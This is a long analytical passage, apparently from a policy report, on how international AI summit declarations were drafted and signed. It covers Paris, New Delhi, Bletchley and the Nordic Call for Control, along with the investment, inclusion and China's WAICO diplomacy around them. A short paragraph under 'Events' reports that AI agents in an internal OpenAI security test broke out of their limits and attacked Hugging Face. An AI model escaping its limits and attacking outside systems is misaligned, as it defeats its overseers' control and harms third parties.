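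The two texts also differ in other ways, however. Companies signed the Paris Call, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. France had gathered the signatories at a meeting, unlike the Nordic leaders, and Japan had seven more weeks to decide. The record is consistent with some influence from the host but can't separate it from these other differences.

#### How little a text asks

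Of the rival explanations, the theory of depth and breadth makes the most definite prediction, that weaker texts get more signatures. The texts at the extremes fit this prediction. The Paris Call, which has the most commitments, had nine signatory countries on its second day, while the largely voluntary New Delhi Declaration had about ten times as many. REAIM lost support as its texts became more concrete.

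The texts in between fit the pattern less well. The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul leaders' declaration and the Call for Control never use "commit", and the number of countries that signed them ranges from 10 to 28. In Seoul, the ministers' text drew more signatories than the leaders' vaguer one because the ministers' meeting was larger. Seven texts are too few for any statistical method to separate the effects of at least five possible causes. The most demanding text is also the newest and may still gain signatures.

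Comparing one government's choices in similar conditions is more reliable than comparing totals, and the American decisions of February 2026 come closest to allowing this. In less than three weeks, the administration refused to sign the military text in A Coruña, voted against the UN panel and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The military text would have restricted US armed forces, and the panel gave the UN a role the administration did not want. The New Delhi Declaration required nothing of the United States, and the administration endorsed it even though it was about sharing AI more equally, a subject the administration had disliked in Paris.

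#### Events

An incident can prompt new declarations without determining who signs them. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI security test broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Perspektif reports that researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. The incident helps explain why leaders wrote two frontier texts that autumn. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Oslo all knew about it, but of the three governments, only Norway's signed.

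#### Earlier signatures as a predictor

At first sight, the lists support the stepping-stone prediction that signing a broad text makes a government readier to sign a stronger one. Of the 20 countries on the Call for Control at its launch, 16 had signed the Paris 2025 statement. Those 16 make up 28 percent of the 57 UN members on the Paris list, while the other four make up 3 percent of the 136 members that had not signed it.

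The same calculation for Bletchley gives a similar result. Ten of its 28 countries, or 36 percent, were on the Call at launch, compared with 6 percent of all other UN members. If the Paris summit had taught governments something that made them more willing to act on frontier risk, one would expect its list to predict support for the Call better than Bletchley's, but it doesn't. Both lists mainly identify governments with the staff and interest to take part in AI diplomacy at all, and Støre was likely to contact those governments whatever they had signed before.

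## What the drafts show

Only earlier drafts of a declaration could show whether its host gave up wording on frontier risk to gain more signatories. Some drafts exist for the Paris 2025 statement and the New Delhi Declaration. The European Commission needed approval from EU governments before it could endorse either text, so the Council of the European Union, where those governments meet, sent them drafts. Journalists also obtained a Paris draft from late January 2025.

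### What a draft can prove

Two dated versions of a text show that somebody added, cut or softened a passage between those dates, but not who asked for the change or what that government offered in return. Several governments usually benefit from a change, so knowing who benefits isn't enough to identify who asked for it. In New Delhi, for example, the drafters included a promise to respect "national sovereignty". The phrase suits an American administration that rejects global governance of AI, but it also suits China, whose diplomats have defended sovereignty at the UN for decades.

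Determining who caused a change in a draft requires an account from someone involved in the negotiations. *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech* (Herrero, 2026) reports one such account. In May 2026, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the technology sector's environmental impact in a joint G7 text and was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players". Nobody has given as specific an account of the summit declarations. Even the G7 account came from one side while negotiations were still going on, and France, as host, had a reason to blame someone else if it expected a weak result.

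Drafts also don't show what the host left out because it expected objections. An official who expects ten governments to object to a paragraph on loss of control may never write one. Comparing the versions later would then reveal no cut, even though the wish for signatures had shaped the text from the start. Comparing drafts is therefore a much better way to rule out a late bargain than an early one.

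### Three versions of the Paris statement

According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission announced in November 2024 that it intended to endorse the Paris summit's statements. On 2 December it received authority to negotiate them. Its officials showed drafts to a working party of national delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January, and on 4 February they submitted a final version, revised after the delegations' feedback.

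In the week before the summit, the AI policy publication Transformer printed a full draft dated 30 January in *Leaked*, having received it from several sources. The date suggests that EU delegations discussed this version on 31 January. The cover note to the Council's copy of 7 February lists only a small change to the title since the version of 4 February.

The table compares both drafts with the adopted statement, using the copy on the Canadian prime minister's website.

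| Passage | Draft of 30 January | Council copy of 7 February | Adopted statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| Priorities and projects | Six priorities; a public-interest AI platform and two kinds of observatory | Same | Same |
| Existing work on AI governance | Governments note discussions in international forums | Governments have worked towards a "mapping" of AI governance | Governments note discussions in international forums |
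| Safety | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul; a promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity | Same | Same |
| Military AI | No footnote | A footnote limits the statement to civil uses | No footnote |

Footnotes often disappear when people copy a text to a web page, so the last row may reflect only the copying. The other differences are a placeholder, some capital letters, an abbreviation written out, and one sentence.

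In the 30 January draft of that sentence, governments "take notes of efforts and discussions" in forums that deal with AI governance. In the Council of the European Union's copy of 7 February, they instead said they had worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance. The adopted statement went back to the January wording, including the mistaken plural in "take notes". Perhaps EU delegations asked for the mapping and lost it when other governments saw the text, or perhaps France circulated two versions and the EU was looking at the wrong one.

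In either case, EU governments approved a text that differed by one sentence from the one the Commission endorsed on their behalf a few days later. The adopted version is a little weaker, because noting a discussion takes less effort than mapping a field. This is the only substantive softening across the three versions, and it does not concern frontier AI.

### The safety paragraph before the refusals

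The three-sentence safety paragraph, which contains the statement's only use of the word "risks", is identical in all three versions. It was already this thin on 30 January, twelve days before the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, so France did not cut it in a last attempt to win over Washington.

France doesn't seem to have changed anything else for that purpose. American officials reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity and the environment, but those stayed in. Britain said afterwards that it had wanted more on national security, but nobody added any. France had some warning. Transformer published doubts before the summit that the Trump administration would sign, and on the opening day Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported American reluctance.

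France may have left the text alone partly for procedural reasons. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every EU delegation had approved it by the evening of 6 February, after two extensions of the deadline. Rewriting a paragraph for the Americans would have meant reopening a text that 27 governments had just agreed on. Only Italy attached a statement to its vote. It wanted more details before deciding whether to join the public-interest AI platform, and it did not comment on safety.

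France could also go ahead without some signatures, which a G7 chair cannot do. The G7 works by consensus, so a member that objects to a paragraph can hold up the whole text. A summit statement is open to whoever wants to sign, and the host can publish it with two names missing. Axios described agreement by as many nations as possible as a hoped-for outcome in Paris, but France did not need any particular nation to sign. This weakens the idea that bargaining in large groups always dilutes a text, because a government that is free to stay out has less power over the wording than one whose consent the host requires.

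Earlier bargaining is harder to rule out. EU delegations saw their first draft on 14 January, six days before Donald Trump took office, and their second the day after he did. If the 14 January version had a passage on severe risks and the 30 January version did not, the change of government in Washington would be an obvious possible cause, as would the feedback from EU delegations.

*The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. The objections about environmental impact and the UN fit the text, but neither the January draft nor the later versions mention existential risk. The Americans may have objected to an earlier draft, or to something said elsewhere at the summit.

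Torchio gives no source for the objection, and the CSIS account of what American officials disliked does not include existential risk. If American officials did get such a passage removed, they did so within ten days of taking office, yet failed to remove the language on the environment and the UN. This could have happened, since the French organisers cared much more about the environment than about existential risk, but it remains a guess without a draft to support it.

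### How safety researchers reacted to the leak

Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft contained only platitudes, with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Bradley thought that signing it would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the Americans did. A few days later neither country signed, although nothing suggests that the British government was following Bradley's advice.

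Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". A governance expert who spoke anonymously wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies building artificial general intelligence within a few years. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, thought the energy observatory was an important step and the public-interest platform was promising, but asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

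These critics were judging the draft against the Seoul ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds, which is fair because France had signed the plan. So they were mostly objecting to what the draft left out, and nobody told Transformer that an earlier draft had been better.

By the first morning of the summit, the leaked statement was "the talk of the town," according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, which calls it vague and without firm commitments. Opponents had several days after the leak to press for changes, but the final safety paragraph was identical to the leaked one. Public criticism from specialists seems to have had no effect on the wording, at least when it came this late.

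Jessica Galissaire gave Euronews (2025) a more general explanation, that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the smallest common denominator often produces a very weak statement. This practitioner's account matches the theory of breadth and depth, and it may well describe what happened before 30 January. It doesn't describe the last twelve days, when the drafters removed nothing on safety because so little was left to remove.

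### France's choice of subject

France had decided on a different kind of summit long before anybody saw a draft. CSIS points to the change of name from a summit on AI safety to one on AI "action". The new name was already in use in May 2024, when the Seoul ministers wrote that they wanted their proposals on severe risk ready "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France". Joe Biden was then still president and Britain had a Conservative government, so neither country's later election can explain France's choice.

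The summit's agenda followed from its name. The Council of the European Union told EU ambassadors that the summit would have a broader scope than the previous two, with five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risk had no topic of its own, though it could have come up under trust or governance.

The organisers were also sceptical of catastrophic AI risks. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for President Macron, called them "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them, Transformer reported. The opening address was similarly dismissive, according to RUSI. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats and companies' safety frameworks hired rooms in hotels around Paris, and the discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room.

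The seating plan, the name and the agenda together make it likely that the drafters simply did not think frontier risk was important enough to write about. The seating plan alone is weak evidence about a text, and a host who thinks a risk is exaggerated can still include a sentence on it to please guests.

The drafters also wrote the statement before the discussions it describes. On 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened, they had already written that participants "have discussed, at a Summit for the first time" issues of AI and energy. Diplomatic officials normally settle the text before leaders announce it, so a declaration is poor evidence of what ministers talked about or learned at a summit.

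### New Delhi's eleven days without a change

The available texts for New Delhi are two copies from the Council of the European Union and the adopted declaration. The first copy, which the Council sent to a working party on 10 February 2026, is labelled "revised", so at least one version came before it. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "catastrophic". It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, as often as the final declaration does. The Council circulated the same text again on 13 February, this time for formal endorsement.

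*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), published on 21 February, reproduces the adopted declaration in full. Its promises, subjects and qualifications are the same as in the draft of 10 February, but the English has been corrected. For example, "to fostering" shared understanding is now "to foster", and "complimentarily" is now "complementarity". The newspaper may have made a few of the smaller corrections itself.

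India, the host, was still seeking signatures during this time, and postponed publication of the declaration from Friday 20 February to the next day. On Friday, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said more than 70 signatories had joined and he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he told reporters, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. After the declaration was published, the Oman Observer reported the same explanation from the Indian government.

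This is the clearest statement by any host that it wanted breadth for its own sake, but the drafts suggest that India did not trade content for signatures in the last stage. It gained more than ten signatories over that weekend without changing the substance of the text, so it was offering them time and perhaps persuasion, but no concessions on the text. It had little choice, because 70 governments had already agreed to the text and any change for another would have sent officials back to all of them.

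The draft lists its supporters as placeholders, countries "A", "B" and "C", so the text was written before the names were added. Any bargaining over the wording must have ended by 10 February, when the declaration went out as a revised text with its qualifications already in it.

#### Who wanted "voluntary"

No delegation has publicly taken credit for the repeated "voluntary" or the absence of "safety", but the United States is the obvious candidate. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, took the American endorsement as a sign that the administration may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. By the summer, the administration had issued domestic executive actions that Brookings describes as voluntary, focused on security and putting adoption first. The New Delhi paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", which refers to "industry-led voluntary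 measures", reads as if written for that policy.

The wording fits American policy, but that doesn't prove American officials wrote it. India may have guessed what Washington would accept, or wanted the same thing for its own industry. The EU has a binding AI law, and its officials may have liked "voluntary" because it kept the declaration from interfering with that law. These explanations could all be true.

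The American government also set out its views in a separate declaration with India, signed on the Friday, which promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to the Oman Observer. Fortune (2026) describes another document, on frontier AI, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced alongside the main declaration. The British and Korean hosts had also used a separate document for the companies' safety commitments in Seoul.

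Side documents make it easier to keep a difficult subject out of the main text, because a delegation that raises it can be referred to another document. A subject can therefore be on the summit's programme but missing from the declaration. In Seoul, governments at least mentioned the companies' pledges in their own declaration. In New Delhi they did not, so the 86 countries that signed took no position on what frontier developers had promised.

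MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), based on a draft that the EU was considering, summarised one of the draft's aims as AI that is "safe and trustworthy", although the draft said "secure, trustworthy and robust". The journalist probably used "safe" out of habit, after governments had used the word at three earlier summits.

### Bletchley and the UN panel

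Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of its two-day summit, so officials had finished the text before most of the discussions, as they later did in Paris and New Delhi. Without a draft, we can't tell whether British officials included the passages on the digital divide and developing countries on their own initiative or to please China, Brazil or India. The repeated "as appropriate" could likewise be a concession to other governments that did not want to regulate, or a precaution by a British government that also did not want to regulate.

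The signed declaration is more informative than the missing drafts. China signed a warning of catastrophic harm, so it either did not ask for that warning to be removed or asked without success. A varied group of governments can therefore accept strong language on frontier risk if the host proposes it.

The 22 countries that signed both texts had no known objection to a milder version of the same warning. Of the other 36 countries on the Paris list, some had never taken a public position on frontier AI and a few might have refused it, though several later signed much stronger texts.

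The UN resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance was drafted in a more orderly way. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, circulating a first draft in March 2025 and a series of revisions before the General Assembly adopted the text in August. In a process like this, delegations can see when a passage changed and know which two governments were responsible for the drafts.

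A revision by the two lead countries reflects their estimate of a compromise, and a state that objected in a closed meeting can let the text pass with no record of its objection. The American objection to the panel was not on record until the vote of February 2026.

In all three versions of the Paris statement, governments reaffirmed their commitment to start the panel and the dialogue, which they had first made in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. France chose to carry this commitment forward but to leave out the Seoul ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds, although the plan was newer than some of the documents the statement cites.

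### How leaders wrote the two frontier texts of 2026

The Call for Control began with a few politicians contacting each other by phone. Zeff and colleagues describe the plan as "nascent" when Støre texted Carney about it. At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. That month, Macron's government was asking the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. Carney's own idea was a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

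The Call's third request, for an institution that could set standards and enable verification, resembles Carney's proposal. He may have influenced it, or he and the Nordic leaders may have reached similar ideas independently. The Finnish presidency credits the Call only to Støre and President Alexander Stubb.

A few like-minded authors can write a stronger text than a conference can, because they don't have to consult anyone who disagrees. The drafters here still considered how to gain broad support. The clause on unequal access to AI's benefits may have helped bring in Kenya and South Africa, and it didn't replace anything on frontier risk. Supporters of issue linkage hope for this outcome, but we can't tell from a single version whether the clause was a concession or planned from the start.

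France's Paris Call followed seven weeks later. It and the Call for Control are separate documents with different hosts, but comparing them gives the closest available view of how language on frontier AI changes as new parties join. The Call for Control, in September, requested mandatory testing and independent evaluation. The Paris Call replaces this with a promise by developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and it omits the international institution.

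AI companies and the US Treasury Secretary were new participants in November, and the companies signed the text themselves. The presence of either could explain the softer wording, as could France's own preferences. But the developers who wanted "where appropriate" also accepted commitments of their own, which nobody had asked them to sign in September. If this was a trade, it secured promises from the firms that build frontier models, which matter more than the signature of a country with no such firms.

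The word "verification" may be a trace of late editing. The copy that the Élysée posted on the evening of 9 November lists it among the signatories' urgent aims, as does the Dutch copy, but the Canadian copy omits it. The word can refer to states checking up on one another, so a government might have had a reason to add or remove it. It is equally possible that an official in Ottawa uploaded the second-to-last draft by mistake.

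The signatories also say that three areas of consensus came from "today's discussions". The Élysée published the text the same evening, and officials had presumably prepared most of it beforehand, as with the Paris statement of 2025.

### Why the broad texts left out frontier risk

If France or India had traded away language on frontier AI for signatures, an earlier draft should contain that language, but no such draft is known. The Paris safety paragraph had its final wording at least twelve days before the summit ended. The whole New Delhi text was final eleven days before publication, while the host was still collecting signatures. A trade in the first weeks of drafting remains possible in both cases, and is somewhat more plausible in New Delhi, where the earliest known version was already a revision and the minister in charge was openly counting signatures.

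Someone had probably also proposed such language before. It was up for discussion in Paris before the drafting began because of the Seoul ministers' plan. It is unknown whether any delegation then insisted on it in January 2025. The British complaint about national security suggests that at least one government would have liked more, but Britain complained after the text was finished.

The best explanation for the Paris text is that France left frontier risk out from the start. It had renamed the summit by May 2024, gave it five other topics, and put a sceptic in charge. The same explanation is likely for New Delhi, but there is less evidence for it, mainly that India organised the summit around seven pillars, none of which concerns severe harm. Hosts may have left the subject out partly because they expected a wider text to attract more governments, so the wish for broad support could have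 influenced the texts without any bargaining.

The Paris text was already weak on frontier risk when the host was still writing "XX" for the number of countries. This differs from the usual worry about broad declarations, which is that each new signatory waters down the text. Governments that want frontier risk in a declaration therefore gain little by arguing over the wording in the last two weeks. They have to persuade the host before it chooses the agenda, or write their own text, as Norway and Finland did.

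## What the backers of inclusion and sustainability texts gained

France and India chose to focus on inclusion and sustainability before they collected signatures, so each presumably expected to gain something from the subject itself. Both governments stated what they hoped for, and journalists counted the money pledged afterward. It is much harder to show that a declaration brought in any of that money. Analysts also credit these governments, and China in particular, with influence over other countries, but nobody has yet measured that influence.

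### France in 2025

President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit to present AI as an opportunity and France as a place to build it. In a speech published on the French government website Vie publique, he said the summit had confirmed €109 billion of private investment, foreign and French, for projects including data centres.

Some of the "confirmed" €109 billion was only planned or possible. According to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*, the total included €20 billion that the Canadian investor Brookfield intended to spend and financing from the United Arab Emirates that might reach €50 billion in the coming years, which together could make up almost two-thirds of it. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris research group, estimated that an ambitious French target for AI computing would cost €250–300 billion, more than twice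 what Macron had announced.

Macron gave the figure on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened, so the investors did not wait to see which governments would sign the statement. None of them needed it to build a data centre. The summit may have mattered more than the statement, because it gave investors an audience and French officials a deadline for negotiations.

France has since attracted similar sums without a declaration. In June 2026, Choose France, the government's yearly event for courting international companies, drew more than €110 billion in pledges for AI and data centres, as Chang (2026) reported in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*. Nachez, in *Choose France 2026*, put the total at €93 billion and counted only €45 billion, from the Japanese investor SoftBank, as firm. The comparison with 2025 is imperfect because the summit may have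 helped build France's reputation among AI investors.

Data-centre projects in France grew from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to nearly 21 gigawatts in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), which covers a warning from the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate. French companies hold only 9 percent of the reserved capacity. The investment also brings few jobs for its size. Montor (2026), in *Data centers*, cites figures from the research firm Trendeo showing €67 billion in data-centre investment in 2025 for 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. The industry promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030.

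The attention to energy also suited France. Its electricity is more than 95 percent low-carbon, according to ConstructionBTP's *La France confirme son attractivité pour les data centers* (2026), and Macron promoted this in his speech. In a dig at President Trump, he said France had no need to "drill, baby, drill" because it could "plug, baby, plug". A declaration on sustainable AI places little burden on such a country and draws investors' attention to its clean power. The speech makes it reasonable to infer, though it does not prove, that French officials chose the framing for this reason.

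France could use up its electricity advantage if it attracts enough data centres. The Shift Project warns that data centres in France could consume up to 117 terawatt-hours in 2050, and Chang reports that officials and investors already expect grid limits to delay projects. A host's promotion of sustainable AI may eventually conflict with its efforts to recruit as many data centres as it can.

The public-interest AI platform was the part of the Paris package aimed most directly at other countries. Signatories agreed to launch it, along with an incubator, to narrow the digital divide. CSIS counts it among the relatively few concrete actions in the statement, but the signatories did not specify a funding amount for it in that text.

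The summit had mixed results for France's standing. CSIS judged that Macron used it to portray France as Europe's leader in AI, but the American and British refusals to sign dominated the news. Some European officials were so disappointed by the lack of tangible results that they considered asking for an end to the summits.

### India in 2026

The Indian government's stated aim was "AI for All", meaning wide and affordable access. After 88 countries and organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters that the world had accepted Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of AI. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, described India as a "key convenor" of the global AI agenda.

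That description has some basis. About 118 countries took part in the summit, the first of the series held in the Global South (loosely, the world's developing countries). India also got the United States and China to endorse the same text, which France had failed to do a year earlier. But one participant in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) found Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. China's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that India got the two rivals to talk to each other.

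India also won language on national sovereignty and on access to AI resources. The government pays domestic start-ups to build models that handle the country's 22 official languages with little computing power, and it can now cite an international text to defend such policies. But neither the declaration nor the summit settled what sovereignty means. In New Delhi the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant American technology. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued for control of the "turn-on and turn-off button", so that no outside supplier could withdraw access.

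A more specific gain on access came from companies, in the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Nolan, developers agreed to strengthen testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, and to publish anonymised usage data to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs. The testing would be useful to India even if no other government had signed anything.

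#### The investment figures

Vaishnaw said India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. By the end of the summit, he cited more than $250 billion for infrastructure, plus about $20 billion in venture capital and similar funding.

The largest pledges run for much longer than two years. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035. If both companies spread their spending evenly, it would total about $50 billion in the first two years, a quarter of Vaishnaw's lower figure. Other investors may fill some of the gap, and companies often build early, but the headline figure is not a reliable guide to how much money will arrive soon.

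Both companies are Indian, and Nolan thinks domestic conglomerates probably account for much of the total. The summit may have persuaded them to announce their plans in the same week, but they had strong reasons to build in their home market anyway. Some of the foreign money also predated the summit, including the $17.5 billion Microsoft had committed to India the year before.

There was much less public money. As the summit opened, the Indian government allocated $1.1 billion to start-ups in AI and other advanced technology, less than 0.5% of the infrastructure pledges. Google announced two $30 million funds, one for AI in government and one for AI in science.

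Human rights groups thought the summit had given India flattering publicity. Amnesty International said that AI in India contributes to mass surveillance and called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections. Focusing on inclusion makes it easier for a host to deflect that criticism, because a government can expand access to AI and still use it to watch its citizens.

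### Developing countries

The UN's 2024 resolution on capacity-building is the fullest joint record of what many African, Asian and Latin American governments wanted. China introduced it, but Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists Algeria, Nigeria, Uganda, Cuba, Indonesia and Pakistan among the early co-sponsors. A sponsor may have cared about only some of its paragraphs, so the resolution is better evidence of shared demands than of any one country's priorities.

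In the resolution, the UN General Assembly recognised that many developing countries lack digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills. It encouraged states to protect linguistic diversity in the training data for large language models. It also stressed the importance of adequate public and private financing, and supported developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in AI governance.

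The recognition is incomplete because the resolution refers to infrastructure in general and never mentions computing power, the resource that poorer countries have most trouble obtaining. Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Governments came closer to addressing the problem in New Delhi, where they took note of a voluntary charter on affordable access to basic AI resources.

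#### Exclusion as a harm

These demands rest on the argument that exclusion from AI is itself a serious harm. In the resolution, the Assembly called eradicating poverty "the greatest global challenge" for sustainable development and said that AI could speed up progress. If AI can help reduce poverty, poor countries' exclusion from it will prolong some of the worst harms that people already suffer.

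President Xi Jinping put this more strongly in Shanghai in July 2026, when he spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice in AI". He had opened the speech with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests he was comparing AI with earlier technologies that made some countries rich long before others. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by China specialists, Johanna Costigan thinks that offers of protection against exclusion probably carry more weight in countries with no frontier developers, which make up most of the world.

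The argument is strongest where the benefit is specific. A family that gets no flood warning because its government lacks a good forecasting system is worse off today, whereas loss of control over a frontier model is a possible future disaster. A health minister with an underfunded hospital may sensibly put the present problem first. The argument is weaker when it assumes that access to AI will reduce poverty, since a country could import models and still lack the electricity, teachers or clinics to make much use of them.

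The people harmed by exclusion are also exposed to frontier risk. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, it would threaten countries with weak health systems more than rich ones. Concern about exclusion is therefore a good reason to include poorer countries in work on frontier risk, but it doesn't justify leaving that work out of a declaration.

#### A say in the rules

Developing countries have mainly gained places in meetings rather than resources. The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance are open to experts and governments from every region. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, gives its members a second venue. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the launch that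 WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

Many of these governments avoid choosing a side. Basu (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes developing countries as wary of ideological quarrels but willing to work with China, the European Union and the United States to advance their own digital development. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, for example, were founding members of WAICO in July 2026. In September, all three also supported the Nordic leaders' Call for Control, backing mandatory tests of frontier models despite their interest in access.

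### China's development-led diplomacy

China's AI diplomacy has grown from proposals into an organisation. China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and won the UN resolution in 2024. In July 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which calls AI "an international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. The plan's 13 points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the conference where the plan was released, and a year later representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement.

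In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", probably a complaint about American limits on advanced chip exports.

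#### What China can show for it

The 2024 resolution was a clear diplomatic success that even the United States supported. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called it "great and far-reaching" (Fortune, 2024). WAICO has given Shanghai the headquarters of an international organisation, and the UN Secretary-General attended its opening. Joining WAICO is also a stronger legal commitment than supporting any of the declarations, because states join through an agreement that they must approve at home.

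Support has shrunk as China has asked for more. Over 140 states sponsored the resolution. About 80 countries and UN entities belong to the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia chair. WAICO had 38 founding members by November 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry in Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). China had just become the first of them to approve the agreement, in a legislative vote reported by Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decline is roughly what the theory of breadth and depth predicts, but WAICO is also only a few months old. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that, according to a Chinese official, Beijing plans to expand WAICO's membership greatly.

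SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members as of August, including 13 African and five Latin American and Caribbean states. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Thailand were not among them, although KrASIA reports that Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference. India has its own claim to speak for developing countries, so it has little reason to strengthen China's.

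#### What analysts infer

Several analysts expect larger gains later. Basu, writing before the founding agreement, thought China would use WAICO to settle positions among friendly states and then bring those positions to the UN. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), likewise expects WAICO to build support for China's UN positions, and also to open markets for Chinese AI. She thinks that for now it mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries.

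Others see a risk that countries will come to depend on Chinese technology. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* quotes Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University, who compares the training programme with the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China financed ports, railways and telecoms abroad. Countries that adopt Chinese models may later buy Chinese infrastructure. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, told CEIAS that training officials and setting standards could gradually make China's state-centred approach look normal. Both forecasts are plausible, but Caster called China's leadership so far "more aspirational than impactful".

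Basu also pointed out in May 2026 that developing countries had not endorsed the new institutions China was proposing. That is now partly out of date, because dozens of governments joined WAICO two months later. But joining doesn't prove that they agree with Chinese ideas about state control, any more than Kenya's support for the Call for Control proves that it agrees with Norway about everything else.

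#### Low cost, or a real contribution

On one reading, China is gaining support while giving little in return. Its 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year. If all of them went to the other 37 founding members of WAICO, each country would get about 27 a year, which is enough to train some officials but far too few to build an AI industry. Blablová notes that little is known about how WAICO will pay for its work. A resolution that encourages rich countries to help poor ones also commits China to nothing, particularly while it counts itself as a developing country.

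China says it provides public goods, and its open-weight models are the best evidence for that. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House. The Chinese models are free or cheap, and users can adapt them to local languages. But Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told CEIAS that open release leaves Chinese developers with almost no power to charge for their models and little visible profit.

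The models reached developing countries through the market, though, and would have done so without a UN resolution or WAICO. Their usefulness also depends on hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced just before the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a university without a cluster of advanced chips could download it but not run it. Access could also narrow, because Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed whether to keep letting foreigners download the most capable models.

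China's published work on extreme risks suggests that inclusion is more than a way to avoid discussing them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) has one chapter on safety, with a section on preventing major global risks, and another on inclusiveness. It treats the two as parts of a single UN-centred framework. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group that produced the report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed organisation, and the group included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several state research bodies. The report also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking, so it serves China's interests as well as safety.

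Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, called this his first known reference to that risk from AI. She doubted that it showed concern about models pursuing their own aims, since Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including political control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also in DigiChina, saw a modest but real change, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches. She added that China still imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models themselves.

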